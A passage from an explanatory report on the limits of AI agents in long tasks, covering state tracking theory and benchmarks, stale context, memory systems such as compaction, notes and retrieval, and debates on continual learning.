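If accuracy per step limits agents, better short-answer reasoning should help them. Under the strong form of the missing-capability explanation, it should not, but the execution experiments are evidence against that view. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions in one turn, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. DeepSeek had trained R1 on mathematics problems, not on long chains of additions. Some of the improvement came from writing out the reasoning rather than from the training, but either way, a method that developers use for short problems let the model carry out many more steps.

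Failure rates that rise during a task suggest a problem other than basic accuracy, but training may still be able to fix it. Reasoning removed self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, and the ability to repair mistakes varies widely between models. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under complicated restrictions, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors after detailed feedback, while OpenAI's o3 corrected only 19%. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that a small Qwen model repaired 19% of its faulty steps in long tasks, and used examples of recovery in RL to teach the model to do better. The training-gap explanation seems more plausible here, since recovery looks like a weak but improving ability.

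Planning failures are harder to explain by low accuracy per step. According to *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), an agent that always picks the step that looks best can commit itself to a dead end, even though each choice seemed reasonable at the time. Judging each step more accurately on its own would not help, because the agent needs to consider where the step leads. But looking even one step ahead avoids some of these dead ends, which suggests that using the model differently may supply part of the missing ability.

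Length alone also cannot explain why agents do worse on ordinary office work than on software tasks that take people equally long. Agents must make more errors in office work or be less likely to fix them. An agent can learn from a failed software test that it has broken something, but a badly judged email or a misleading chart produces no error message. An agent that relies on such messages will do worse in office work even if it makes no more mistakes there.

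## Keeping track of a changing situation

An agent can repair a mistake only if it knows how things stand now, and its own actions keep changing that. State tracking means keeping a correct record of a situation as a series of actions changes it. Formally, it means computing

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

over and over. Here *sₜ* is the state after *t* actions, *aₜ* is the next action, and *f* is the rule that determines the new state. In a pure test of state tracking, the model knows the starting state and the rule, and it sees every action. It needs no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong answer means it lost track.

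### Five cups and a code repository

Balls A, B, C, D and E lie under cups 1 to 5, in that order. Someone swaps the contents of cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, and finally 1 and 5. The order of the balls changes to CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA and finally ADEBC.

The order of the swaps matters. After the first two swaps, ball A is under cup 5, but it would be under cup 3 if they had happened in the opposite order. A running total is easier in this respect, because the numbers can be added in any order. The record is small, since five balls have only 120 possible arrangements however long the list of swaps, but a single missed swap can make the final answer wrong.

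For an agent fixing the discount fault in the online shop, the state includes which files it has changed, which tests now fail and which instructions still apply. Suppose it corrects the discount code, sees the refund test fail and edits the refund code to make it pass. The user then writes that refunds should stay as they were, so the agent undoes the refund edit and the test fails again. The agent has lost track of the state if it still believes the test passes, or if it goes back to repairing refunds because the user asked for that in an earlier message.

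Unlike the cups, the repository records much of its own state. The agent can list the changed files or run the tests again, but only the conversation shows which instructions the user has withdrawn.

### What a transformer can compute without writing anything down

Most language models use a design called the transformer, which passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer works on the whole text at once. A longer text adds work to each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of sequential steps stays the same.

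Following the cups one swap at a time takes as many sequential steps as there are swaps. The model could take fewer steps by combining the first two swaps into one rearrangement while it combines the next two into another, then combining those results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,000 swaps then takes about 10 rounds of combining, and a list of a million takes about 20. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, and most theorists believe no practical method can avoid this.

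Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, set out the argument using two classes of problem. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, as long as the size of the circuit grows no faster than a polynomial. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The argument has two proved parts and one conjecture:

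- **Proved:** a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and numbers whose length in bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length.
- **Proved:** tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If fixed-depth circuits could do it, the two classes would be the same.
- **Conjectured:** the two classes are different. Most theorists accept this, but nobody has proved that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰.

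If the conjecture is true, no transformer of this kind can track five cups through lists of every length without writing anything down. The argument works only for five or more objects. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) confirms that essentially all known results place transformers that answer at once inside TC⁰.

State-space models, an alternative to transformers, read text in order and update a running summary as they go, but Merrill and colleagues proved that the common types, including Mamba, have the same limit as transformers. In their experiments, neither transformers nor these models learned to combine rearrangements with a fixed number of layers, while a simple recurrent network, an older design, learned to do so with one. They also found that a small change to the update rule removed the limit. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank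 Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) describes a similar change that lets a single block of a recent Mamba model track swaps whose order matters. Developers could therefore change the design to avoid the limit if it proved important.

The theorem does not give a list length at which any particular model must fail. A model with a few dozen layers could in principle handle very long lists by using the pairing shortcut, though it may never learn that method in training.

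### How written-out reasoning helps

The limit applies only when a model answers immediately, without written reasoning. When it reasons in writing, each token becomes part of the input for the next, and each new token adds another pass through the layers. In the cup example, the model can write down the new arrangement after every swap. Each line depends only on the previous line and one swap, so the work per line stays the same however long the list of swaps is.

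In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that writing out intermediate steps is enough for any problem with a fixed number of possible states, provided the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length. If the steps grow only with the logarithm of that length, the model gains much less power. According to *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), transformers with a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related proof by Li and colleagues for models whose numbers have a fixed length. These theorems show that suitable weights exist but, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, not that a model can learn to use the steps well.

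Written reasoning also let models add up much longer lists in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. But the theorem cannot explain why DeepSeek-V3 did so badly without it, because adding up a list is a TC⁰ problem, which a transformer could in principle solve without writing anything down.

### Tests with long lists of changes

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests the theory with StateBench, a benchmark made up of lists of up to 64,000 changes to a set of variables. The researchers trained small transformers on lists of 8 to 256 changes. They also tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 without special training.

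| Kind of change | Example | Small transformers trained on the task | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a value once | x = 4 | Learned it, but failed on much longer lists | Strong |
| Overwriting a value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Learned it, but failed on much longer lists | Strong |
| Changing a value by an amount | x = x + 5 | Failed on much longer lists | Fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |
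| Swapping two values | x and y trade values | Did not fully learn it even at training lengths | Fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |

The last row fits the theory for transformers that answer immediately. Other results suggest that the models' design is not the main problem. The leading models also failed when values rose or fell by a given amount, although the researchers proved that an idealised transformer could track such changes through lists of any length.

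A model with 7 billion weights, part transformer and part recurrent network, did no better than chance at tracking swaps after ordinary pretraining. Its design can in theory track them, and much smaller models of the same type learned to do so when trained on the task. Pretrained models also did better when a list resembled a familiar test about "magic numbers" than when it described the same changes as edits to spreadsheet cells. A limit on what the design can compute would not explain this difference, because it would apply to both wordings.

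Agents that work with code need the harder kinds of tracking. The researchers measured the share of steps in a program where changing a variable's value could affect the final output. The share was high for their lists of increments and swaps, and low for the other two kinds. For real Python functions, it tended to be either very high or very low.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) includes a test with 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. After a long list of swaps, the model must answer a question about the balls on one table. With 512,000 tokens of input, leading models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often did no better than simple guessing on this and two similar tasks. They did much better with shorter inputs. At 8,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.8's average over six tracking tasks was 2.0 standard deviations above the mean for all models and lengths. At 128,000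 tokens it was 0.8 above, while simple guessing was 0.4 below.

Yen and colleagues told the models not to write code and gave reasoning models about 16,000 extra tokens to think. A 128,000-token input contains roughly 10,000 swaps if each takes about a dozen tokens to describe, but only about 100 involve the table in question, so the allowance should have been enough. Many models worked through every swap anyway until they ran out of tokens, and one Qwen model reached number 817. Doubling the allowance to 32,000 tokens helped little. These models evidently had trouble deciding which changes mattered, as well as keeping up with them.

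One variation does support the theory's distinction between kinds of change. In a task about piles of coins, most changes originally added or removed a coin. When Yen and colleagues made 90% of the changes swaps between piles, four models' scores fell by as much as half on shorter inputs.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures whether models' scores improve over repeated playthroughs of a board game, not how well they keep track of a changing situation. A single playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, but software runs the game, so a player does not have to keep the whole position in mind.

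### Knowing when to look again

Most agents do not have to track everything by reasoning alone. They can write a few lines of code to follow the cups perfectly, or reopen a file if they are unsure what it contains, but the difficulty in practice is knowing when to do either.

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gave agents 40 questions to answer from a set of files. One or more facts in the files were false when the agent read them. The software corrected those facts immediately afterwards, but the false version stayed in the agent's context window. All three models answered every question correctly when the files were right from the start. The table shows how many they answered correctly when the files changed.

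| Help given | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| A notice that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A required look at what had changed | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Scaffold corrects or removes the old text | 40 | 40 | 40 |

We can learn little about the agents' judgement from the top row, because they got no notice that a file had changed. The second row is more informative. After a notice, GLM 5.2 reread a file in 18 of the 40 tasks and got 17 of those right. It got only 6 of the other 22 right. Rereading may not explain the whole difference, because some of the notices came only as the agent was about to answer, and it may have reread more often when the question was easier. Still, the model didn't reread a file in more than half the tasks, though it can easily open one.

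Agents have more trouble with changes during real programming work. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) stopped coding agents partway through a task and saved the workspace and the conversation. They then continued twice from that point, once with nothing changed and once with a relevant change, such as a colleague's edit, a different tool interface or a new user goal. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones. Claude Fable 5.1's success rate fell from 62% to 18%, and all 17 systems did worse after a change.

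In one case, a colleague added a function to Django, a widely used web framework. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, first used the function, then deleted it while fixing the original bug. All 39 original tests passed, so they did not reveal that the agent had removed the colleague's work.

Part of the overall drop comes from stricter marking, because after a change an agent also had to recover in an acceptable way and, where relevant, get fresh information before finishing. No system succeeded in both continuations when the change made earlier evidence outdated. Some of those failures may be due more to a skipped check than to faulty code. Agents coped much better with some other changes. When users edited the code themselves, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in both continuations, or finished before the change, about 61% of the time.

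Huang and colleagues then helped five systems by announcing the change, showing the agent the current state and deleting the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the rate of success in both continuations by 6 to 9 percentage points, to between 11% and 18%. In four of the five systems, deleting the old conversation helped most, which suggests that outdated text misleads agents even when they also have the correct information. Raising the token allowance from 4 million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points.

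Two of the five systems, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.8-27B, had completed only 19% and 13% of the unchanged continuations, so the help may have restored much of their lost performance even though the rate was only 11% to 18%. GPT-6 Astra, which had completed more of the unchanged continuations, was not among the five.

Agents also overlook useful information that they have already seen. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in environments where they could come across a complete solution to their task. On Terminal-Bench, agents saw the solution in about 80% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, agents read that a command returned the complete solution in more than 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%. An agent trained not to cheat might avoid such a command on purpose, so these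 figures are weaker evidence of inattention than they seem.

That objection does not apply to *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which hides what an agent's tools do, so the agent must learn by trying them. Agents correctly worked out how the tools behaved but did not use this knowledge when the environment changed.

### An unreliable ability and a missing habit

Together, the tests suggest that models can track a changing situation, but do it unreliably over long stretches and often fail to check. If they lacked the ability, they would do badly from the start. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared how models updated their beliefs, for example about an opponent's strategy, with the correct updates under probability theory. The models' updates were roughly right early in a game and got worse as it went on. In the early rounds, the beliefs researchers measured inside the models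 were also closer to the ideal than the models' stated beliefs.

Simple routines help agents, which is evidence that they are missing a habit. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) reports that agents formed a much more accurate picture of their environment when a framework made them gather evidence about it during a task. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes agents that keep an old belief after seeing evidence against it. Its remedy is to have the agent write down what it expects, compare that with what it sees and revise its belief.

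*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) proposes adding one sentence to coding agents' instructions to keep them from following outdated ones. Programmers often leave standing instructions for agents in a file and forget to update it. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a programming library, one such file still listed version 18 for 13 days. In another case, an outdated file specified decimal fractions for amounts of money, and agents used them even though the existing code stored whole cents. An instruction cannot supply an ability that a model lacks, so if the extra sentence works, the agents were already able to compare the file with the code.

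Training may have discouraged agents from checking for changes. Huang and colleagues note that in most coding benchmarks, nothing changes except through the agent's own actions. If training environments work the same way, rereading a file that the agent has not edited uses a turn and never improves the score. Developers could build environments in which files and instructions change partway through, and reward agents for noticing. Xi and colleagues found that errors from inconsistent memory were much rarer in agents that had practised in the shop where they were tested, which gives some reason to expect this to work. But none of these studies compares agents with different amounts of practice in changing environments.

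The missing-capability explanation is stronger where the agent has nothing to look up. The agent can't run a command to find out whether a user withdrew an instruction 300 messages ago, or which of two conflicting requests came later. It has to work that out from the conversation, and it does so less reliably as the conversation grows. If the scaffold has already cut those messages to make room, the agent can't work it out unless it wrote the change down.

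## Memory that lasts beyond one session

Because using a model does not change its weights, each session starts afresh. An agent that spent Monday finding out that the online shop's refund code depends on its discount code will know this on Tuesday only if software puts the fact back into its context window. Chatbot memory features work the same way. *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI* (Dobson, 2026) describes them as selected summaries of past conversations that the application inserts beside the current prompt, so that an unchanged model appears to remember.

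An agent's persistent memory therefore consists of stored text, and someone or something has to decide what to store and when to load it.

### A longer context window

The simplest approach is to keep the session going. Every instruction, file and result then stays available word for word until the context window fills up. But agents fill windows quickly. At Ord's guess of a million tokens for every hour or two of human work, a working week would fill a million-token window 20 to 40 times. A standard transformer also compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a session roughly quadruples the computation needed for these comparisons.

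Performance often drops before the window is full, as it did in the tests with five cups and three balls. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems therefore start shortening the text well before they run out of room. One method that takes little compute is to delete bulky material that the agent could fetch again. In 2025 Anthropic introduced a feature that removes old tool results, such as the contents of files, and keeps the conversation around them. Together with a folder for notes, it improved performance by 39% on the company's own test. Deletion does harm when the agent can't get the same result again, for instance because a website has changed.

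### Summaries that replace the old text

Compaction means replacing most of the text in the context window with a summary. In the usual procedure, which *CompactionRL* (2026) describes, the model summarizes the work so far when the remaining space falls below a set threshold. The scaffold then clears the window and loads the summary, followed by the last few steps word for word, and the agent continues from there.

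The agent has to write the summary before it knows which details it will need. In the June 2025 essay, Patel complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard to find together. The optimisation was still in the code, but the summary had left out the reason for it. Suppose the shop's code fetches all its prices in one awkward block because fetching them separately took ten seconds. Without that reason, the block looks clumsy, and an agent asked to tidy the file will sensibly replace it with something simpler and slower.

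Such losses could compound with repeated compaction. If each summary keeps a given detail with probability *q*, the detail survives *k* summaries with probability *qᵏ*. If *q* is 95%, the detail has about a 36% chance of surviving 20 summaries and a 13% chance of surviving 40, which is roughly how many a working week would require.

Some agents lose details even faster. *AMBER* (2026) measured how long agents that rewrite their whole memory at every step keep error messages about invalid actions. All of the agents' memories still contained the message one step later, but only 26% did after two steps and fewer than 1% after five. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that could only add to their memory.

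Slower rewriting does less damage. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent rewrote its text memory every night to keep it within a size limit. It could answer between 59% and 89% of questions about material from one to ten nights earlier, and it did no worse on the older material. Details that survive the first rewriting may be those the agent treats as important, so *qᵏ* is probably too low for them. The agent never dropped a whole item to stay within the limit, but it did drop about 52 details over ten nights. Patel's agent likewise kept the item but lost a detail that mattered.

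*CompactionRL* found that success depended on which model wrote the summaries, even when the model doing the work stayed the same, so better summaries are possible. But more elaborate methods may add little. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tried five kinds of compaction with four leading models on three sets of long tasks, including one in which agents reproduce research papers. None consistently beat a plain summary by the agent itself, not even one that saved the complete old text to a file. The agent has to realise that the summary lacks something before it will open the file. Tasks like these also leave most of their results in files, so compaction may do less harm in them than in work that depends on what a customer said last week.

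### Notes the agent writes

An agent uses a summary to continue its current job, but it saves notes for later jobs in files that remain after the session ends. It loses anything it didn't judge worth writing down.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026) examines how well its Claude models make that judgement. Anthropic sells both the models and the memory software, so it was testing its own product. In one experiment, which used a task from Continual Learning Bench, Claude queried a database to answer a question, learned the correct answer and could then write a note. Each new question began in a fresh session, with only the folder of notes carried over.

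*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the article, gives the average scores. Notes raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 0.655 to 0.838 and Claude Opus 5's from 0.564 to about 0.82. The newer model gained less because it did better without notes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.833 with notes. Because the final scores are so similar, the test, or this kind of note, may not allow much higher ones.

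Older models used the folder badly. According to a Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses and read its notes before answering less than half the time. Telling it to read its notes first and then test its guesses nearly doubled its score. Sonnet 5 read its notes nine times out of ten without a reminder. Most of Opus 5's entries gave a rule and explained how the model knew it was right. But when the researchers told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only their failures, both lost most of the benefit.

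Anthropic also had its models play Pokémon Red, a video game in which a player crosses a large map and wins badges. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. It made a file for every battle, object and character it met, and most soon went out of date. It once spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game. Claude Fable 5 had four badges and nine files plus a general one. It saved plans, routes and rules, and left out anything the screen displayed, such as its money and position. Opus 5.5 kept similar notes and finished the game.

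It is hard to say how much of this progress came from the notes. The essay *on getting unstuck*, about Claude's attempts at the game, attributes the eventual success to steady gains in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision, with some help from the scaffold. Giving Sonnet 3.7 the notes that Fable 5 wrote would help separate these causes.

Even Fable 5's short notes were not all reliable. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, it changed the rhythm of its button presses and succeeded immediately. It then wrote a rule to change the rhythm after three failures. The game decides catches partly by chance, so the success may have been luck, in which case the note carries a false belief into every later session.

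Agents can also turn uncertain statements into firm ones when they write notes. In an example from *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a woman planned to build an academy, but the rewritten memory recorded that she was already building it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) checked the stored memories of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When the agents stored a proposal that the user had never responded to, they recorded it as an established fact 86% to 100% of the time. OpenJarvis kept the limits on a proposal, such as the situation it was meant for, only 4% to 11% of the time.

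Such distortions matter almost as much as forgetting. *Memory Is a Derivation* asked three models questions they could answer only from one particular memory. Removing that memory raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 percentage points, and distorting it raised the rate by 84 to 93 points. In real work, a distorted note could easily be worse than a missing one, because an agent with no note may think to ask.

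### Retrieval from stored records

Once the stored text is too long to load, the scaffold has to pick out the relevant parts. A common system, Mem0, has a model extract short facts from each exchange. It converts each fact into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new message arrives, the system converts it the same way and loads the facts with the most similar lists. By then, the system no longer has the original wording or anything the model left out as unimportant.

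Kumar (2026) argues in *The bitter lesson for agent memory* that this throws information away before anyone knows what the question will be. Kumar proposes keeping the complete log and letting the agent search it when a question comes up. Kumar reports that this matched or beat the specialised systems on the major memory benchmarks, and that it worked better with stronger models. Kumar works for Hatchery, which sells software for agents.

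By contrast, theahura (2026), a software developer writing under a pseudonym, reports in *Agentics* that searching past sessions gave coding agents no benefit when they had other sources of context. The developer's company had built a product on the opposite assumption, which makes the admission more believable. The two results probably differ because the agents needed different information. Memory benchmarks test recall of things that only the log contains, while a code repository already records most of what a programmer needs. The reason for an optimisation is one exception, but a comment next to the code would preserve it better than a log that nobody thinks to search.

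An agent can also fail to retrieve a memory it has stored. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six memories before each task. When a puzzle came back and the right rule was in storage, the framework loaded that rule 40 out of 154 times.

Even when the search succeeds, the agent may not use what it finds. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) counted 55 trials in which the search had returned the correct, most recent value, and the agent acted on it in only 30. Better search barely changed that rate. In another setting, agents given the full transcript still ignored up to half of the facts they needed. An agent with both this weakness and the framework's would apply a stored rule about one time in seven. The framework's weakness is in the software and should be fairly easy to repair,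 but the failure to use retrieved facts is in the model and resembles agents' failure to reread files after being told the files had changed.

### Review of the records between sessions

A model can also review its logs and notes when it has no task. Anthropic calls this dreaming. The model compares its notes with the original records, corrects mistakes, merges duplicates and may write new pages that link related notes. The review can make the recorded information easier to use, but it adds no new information.

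In one Pokémon game, a review corrected a mistake in Claude's notes. Claude had noted that a building it used as a landmark was east of Mount Moon, but the building was to the west. Relying on the note, Claude believed it had already crossed the mountain. Three times it dropped off a one-way ledge onto the road it had come from. It eventually went back to an earlier town and never reached Cerulean City on the far side. The researchers then ran a review on the same folder. Claude found the contradiction between the note and the log, rewrote the note and, in a new attempt, walked straight to the mountain and on to the city. This is a single case, and the researchers picked a folder that they knew contained a mistake, so it doesn't show how often a review finds errors.

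A larger experiment used about 350,000 files from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. The files contained roughly 420 million tokens, too many for any context window. Over 128 sessions, Opus 5 agents explored the files and wrote linked pages about them, with each session continuing the work of the last. The researchers then graded answers to 25 questions. 机器之心 reports that agents met 53% of the grading criteria using search alone, 48% using only the linked pages, and 61% using both. When the pages came from just two sessions of review, agents using only those pages met 13%.

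With so few questions, the eight-point advantage over search could partly be luck. The pages also took many tokens to produce. Using them with search saved about 20,000 tokens per question compared with search alone, but if each review session took half a million tokens, it would take 3,200 questions to save as many tokens as the sessions had used. A company whose staff consult the same files every day might think that worthwhile.

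Kumar found that when the model was strong, adding review to log search did not improve results. Anthropic's tests on legal documents suggest why findings could differ. On 24 questions about a corporate acquisition, agents with linked pages scored 87% and agents with search alone scored 73%. More than half of those questions needed information from several files. On another task, where most answers could be found in a single document, the pages gave no clear advantage. In a third case, the pages took up 203 kilobytes, more than the 115 kilobytes of documents they described.

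Review can lose information too. In a test with acquisition contracts, several agents wrote the terms into one shared table and overwrote each other's entries. A legal brief based on their pages covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Coverage improved after Claude revised its own instructions to have one agent write a separate page for each contract and quote the terms word for word.

### When the facts change

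A correct note becomes false if the world changes and nobody updates it. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made memory worse than having none. Its main test was a series of 160 tasks, repeated 50 times with different random settings. Only certain tools worked for each type of task, and the system saved which ones had succeeded. Partway through the series, a hidden rule changed and the tools that used to work began to fail, although the tasks looked the same.

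The table gives success rates in percent after the change. The second column is for a memory that only adds notes, and the third is for one that stops using a note when new results contradict it.

| What changed | No memory | Add notes only | Retire contradicted notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tool works, in a simulation | 30.9 | 21.0 | 95.0 |
| Which tool works, with real files | 29.8 | 20.3 | 95.0 |
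| What a user prefers | 83.7 | 13.8 | 87.2 |

Before the change, the memory that only added notes had done well. Afterwards its old successes kept coming back as advice. Zhou and colleagues explain when this outweighs the benefits of remembering. Let *e* be the chance that a search returns an outdated note, *f* the chance that the agent follows it, and *b* the amount by which the notes that are still correct raise the success rate. Memory does more harm than good when

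$$e \times f > b$$

If a search returns the outdated note half the time and the agent follows it in 40% of those cases, the other notes have to raise the agent's success rate by more than 20 percentage points to make memory worth having.

However, a scripted program, not a language model, made the choices in all three tests. A model might switch tools after repeated failures, which would make *f* smaller. The figures are therefore better evidence of how the harm arises than of how large it is. Zhou and colleagues did use a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for separate questions about facts that had changed. It answered 58% correctly when the memory kept old and new facts together, and 89% when new facts replaced old ones.

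Outdated facts mislead some models much more than others. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) gave two Qwen models the current fact along with either an outdated version of it or an unrelated memory of the same length. The prompt made clear which statement was newer. With the unrelated memory, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. With the outdated fact, Qwen2.5 answered only 45% correctly and Qwen3 88%. In one question, the "current" fact falsely named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the outdated one correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais, so pretraining may also have pulled the models towards the old answer.

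Retiring old notes is easy when two notes are plainly about the same thing, such as a customer's address. It is harder when a change makes a note false without mentioning it. If the shop switches to a new payment company, a note about how long refunds take may be wrong, even though nothing in the announcement directly contradicts it. Zhou and colleagues' method scored only 4% on questions that required combining several facts. Hermes, one of the personal agents, still held the outdated value in 27% to 47% of cases after a user revised something. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers that found more work on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or discarding it.

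### What stored text can hold

Sonnet 3.7 filled its notes folder with clutter. Newer Claude models, using much the same kind of folder, write shorter notes, read them without a reminder and get further with them. This suggests that stored text can serve as memory, and that much of the earlier trouble came from how models used it. The training-gap explanation also predicts this improvement, though Anthropic did not separate the effect of practice at keeping notes from everything else that improved between models.

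Patel expected text summaries to be fragile outside software engineering because much of what people learn at work is hard to put into words, as his saxophone comparison illustrates. Anthropic's experiments hardly test this, because the lessons in them, such as how a database is organised, where a building stands or what a contract says, are all easy to write down.

Yet examples can convey more than people manage to state explicitly. In the same essay, Patel described writing with a model whose suggestions were poor until he had rewritten several paragraphs himself. The model then picked up some of his style from those examples, and its suggestions became useful. Its weights had not changed, so what it had learned depended on the text in its context window, and reloading that text would restore it. An agent could likewise store fifty rough transcripts with their edited versions, without a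 list of editing rules.

At 20 to 40 million tokens a week, a year's work comes to between one and two billion tokens, at least a thousand times more than fits in a million-token window. Search avoids this limit when the agent needs one fact, because it can load a single record. But a skill may draw on small lessons from thousands of occasions, which the agent can't load all at once.

A model may also be unable to acquire the skill even when the examples fit in its context window. The forty comments that Epoch AI's staff member gave Claude took up very little of that space, and the article still wasn't good enough to keep. So the missing-capability explanation is weak for facts, rules and reasons, which agents can already store and increasingly do, but it remains plausible for skills that people acquire through practice.

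## Learning on the job

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, draws on more than a hundred hours spent trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. He asked them to turn automatic transcripts into readable text, pick out clips to post online and draft essays with him one passage at a time. These tasks are short and involve only text, so they ought to suit a language model. Patel rated the models five out of ten. He thought that was impressive, but a new employee would have improved from there.

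Patel's editors became very good at their work without anyone building them a practice environment for each part of it. They noticed small things, thought about what the audience liked and what excited Patel, and adjusted how they worked. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice, and that raw intelligence matters less. With a model, he could only improve the instructions. He compares this to teaching a child the saxophone through instructions alone, when a child learns it by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Patel therefore kept paying a person to fix his transcripts, although Claude 4 Opus could technically do it.

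Patel considered one possible solution, in which a smarter model might use a general comment from its user to invent practice problems with checkable answers, then train itself on them. He thought this would be very hard to build and doubted that it would work for many kinds of task. In a later essay, *The next paradigm*, he adds that a learner has to get a lot out of each experience when nobody can repeat the task thousands of times, as in an election campaign.

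Patel also thinks that solving the problem would have effects far beyond his podcast, because copies of a model could share what they learn at work, which people mostly don't do. A single model would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once.

Patel's evidence is narrower than his conclusion, because he describes changing prompts and supplying examples but not training a model on his own edited transcripts. His experience is therefore better evidence about the limits of instructions than about the limits of models.

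### Sutton and Javed on a world too big to learn in advance

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks it is a mistake to train a model and then freeze it. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed discuss Oak Lab, the company they founded to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sutton finds the phrase "continual learning" odd, because until recently nobody used the word "learning" for something that stops.

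Sutton and Javed's main argument is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it. An approximation that works in one office or one month will be wrong in the next, so the agent has to keep correcting it. Sutton and Javed also reject training on synthetic data because it comes from something much smaller than the world.

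If the big world hypothesis is right, an agent with Mechanize's 10,000 years of simulated practice would still be unprepared for much of what it met at work. But Mechanize aims to teach agents how to adapt through varied practice. The hypothesis implies that some part of an agent must keep changing, and that part could be the text in its context window. It would take a separate argument to show that updating this text is not enough.

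### The argument that imitation cannot produce a learner

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes keeping track of information from building knowledge. Better notes help with the first. But no set of notes, he argues, would let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a world expert, because the expert has acquired new ways of thinking, each built on earlier ones.

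Byrnes illustrates the problem with a program that learns to play the Atari game Breakout by RL. It starts with random weights and improves over a million steps. Meanwhile, a transformer learns to predict the program's every move. Researchers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by itself. Byrnes expects the transformer to imitate the play it has seen, but not to keep improving for another ten million moves and discover strategies that the program never used.

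The original program improved because a rule kept changing its weights. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates as it reads. Byrnes accepts that a transformer can do this for a few updates, but thinks it can't for millions that build on one another. On this view, a language model can likewise imitate what someone writes today, or what they would write after a month of studying a branch of mathematics already covered in the model's training data, but not the process by which a person creates a new branch over years.

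In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes proposes an experiment that nobody has done. A developer would train a model on data without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then give the model linear algebra textbooks in its context window, along with problems that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. A sentence about matrices and row operations means nothing to a reader who knows neither concept, and the model has only one pass through its layers to make sense of it before writing the next token. It then starts again with the same weights for the token after that.

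One commenter objected that the model does not start again from nothing, because it can read what it has written. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation that suits it, and use that to understand the next concept. RL could reward it for writing helpful explanations. The theorems on written reasoning support this objection in principle. Byrnes replied that a model could simulate a computer step by step without understanding what the computer was doing, and that no textbook, even one the model writes for itself, could explain advanced linear algebra within a single pass. The two sides disagree about what training will produce in practice, which no theorem settles.

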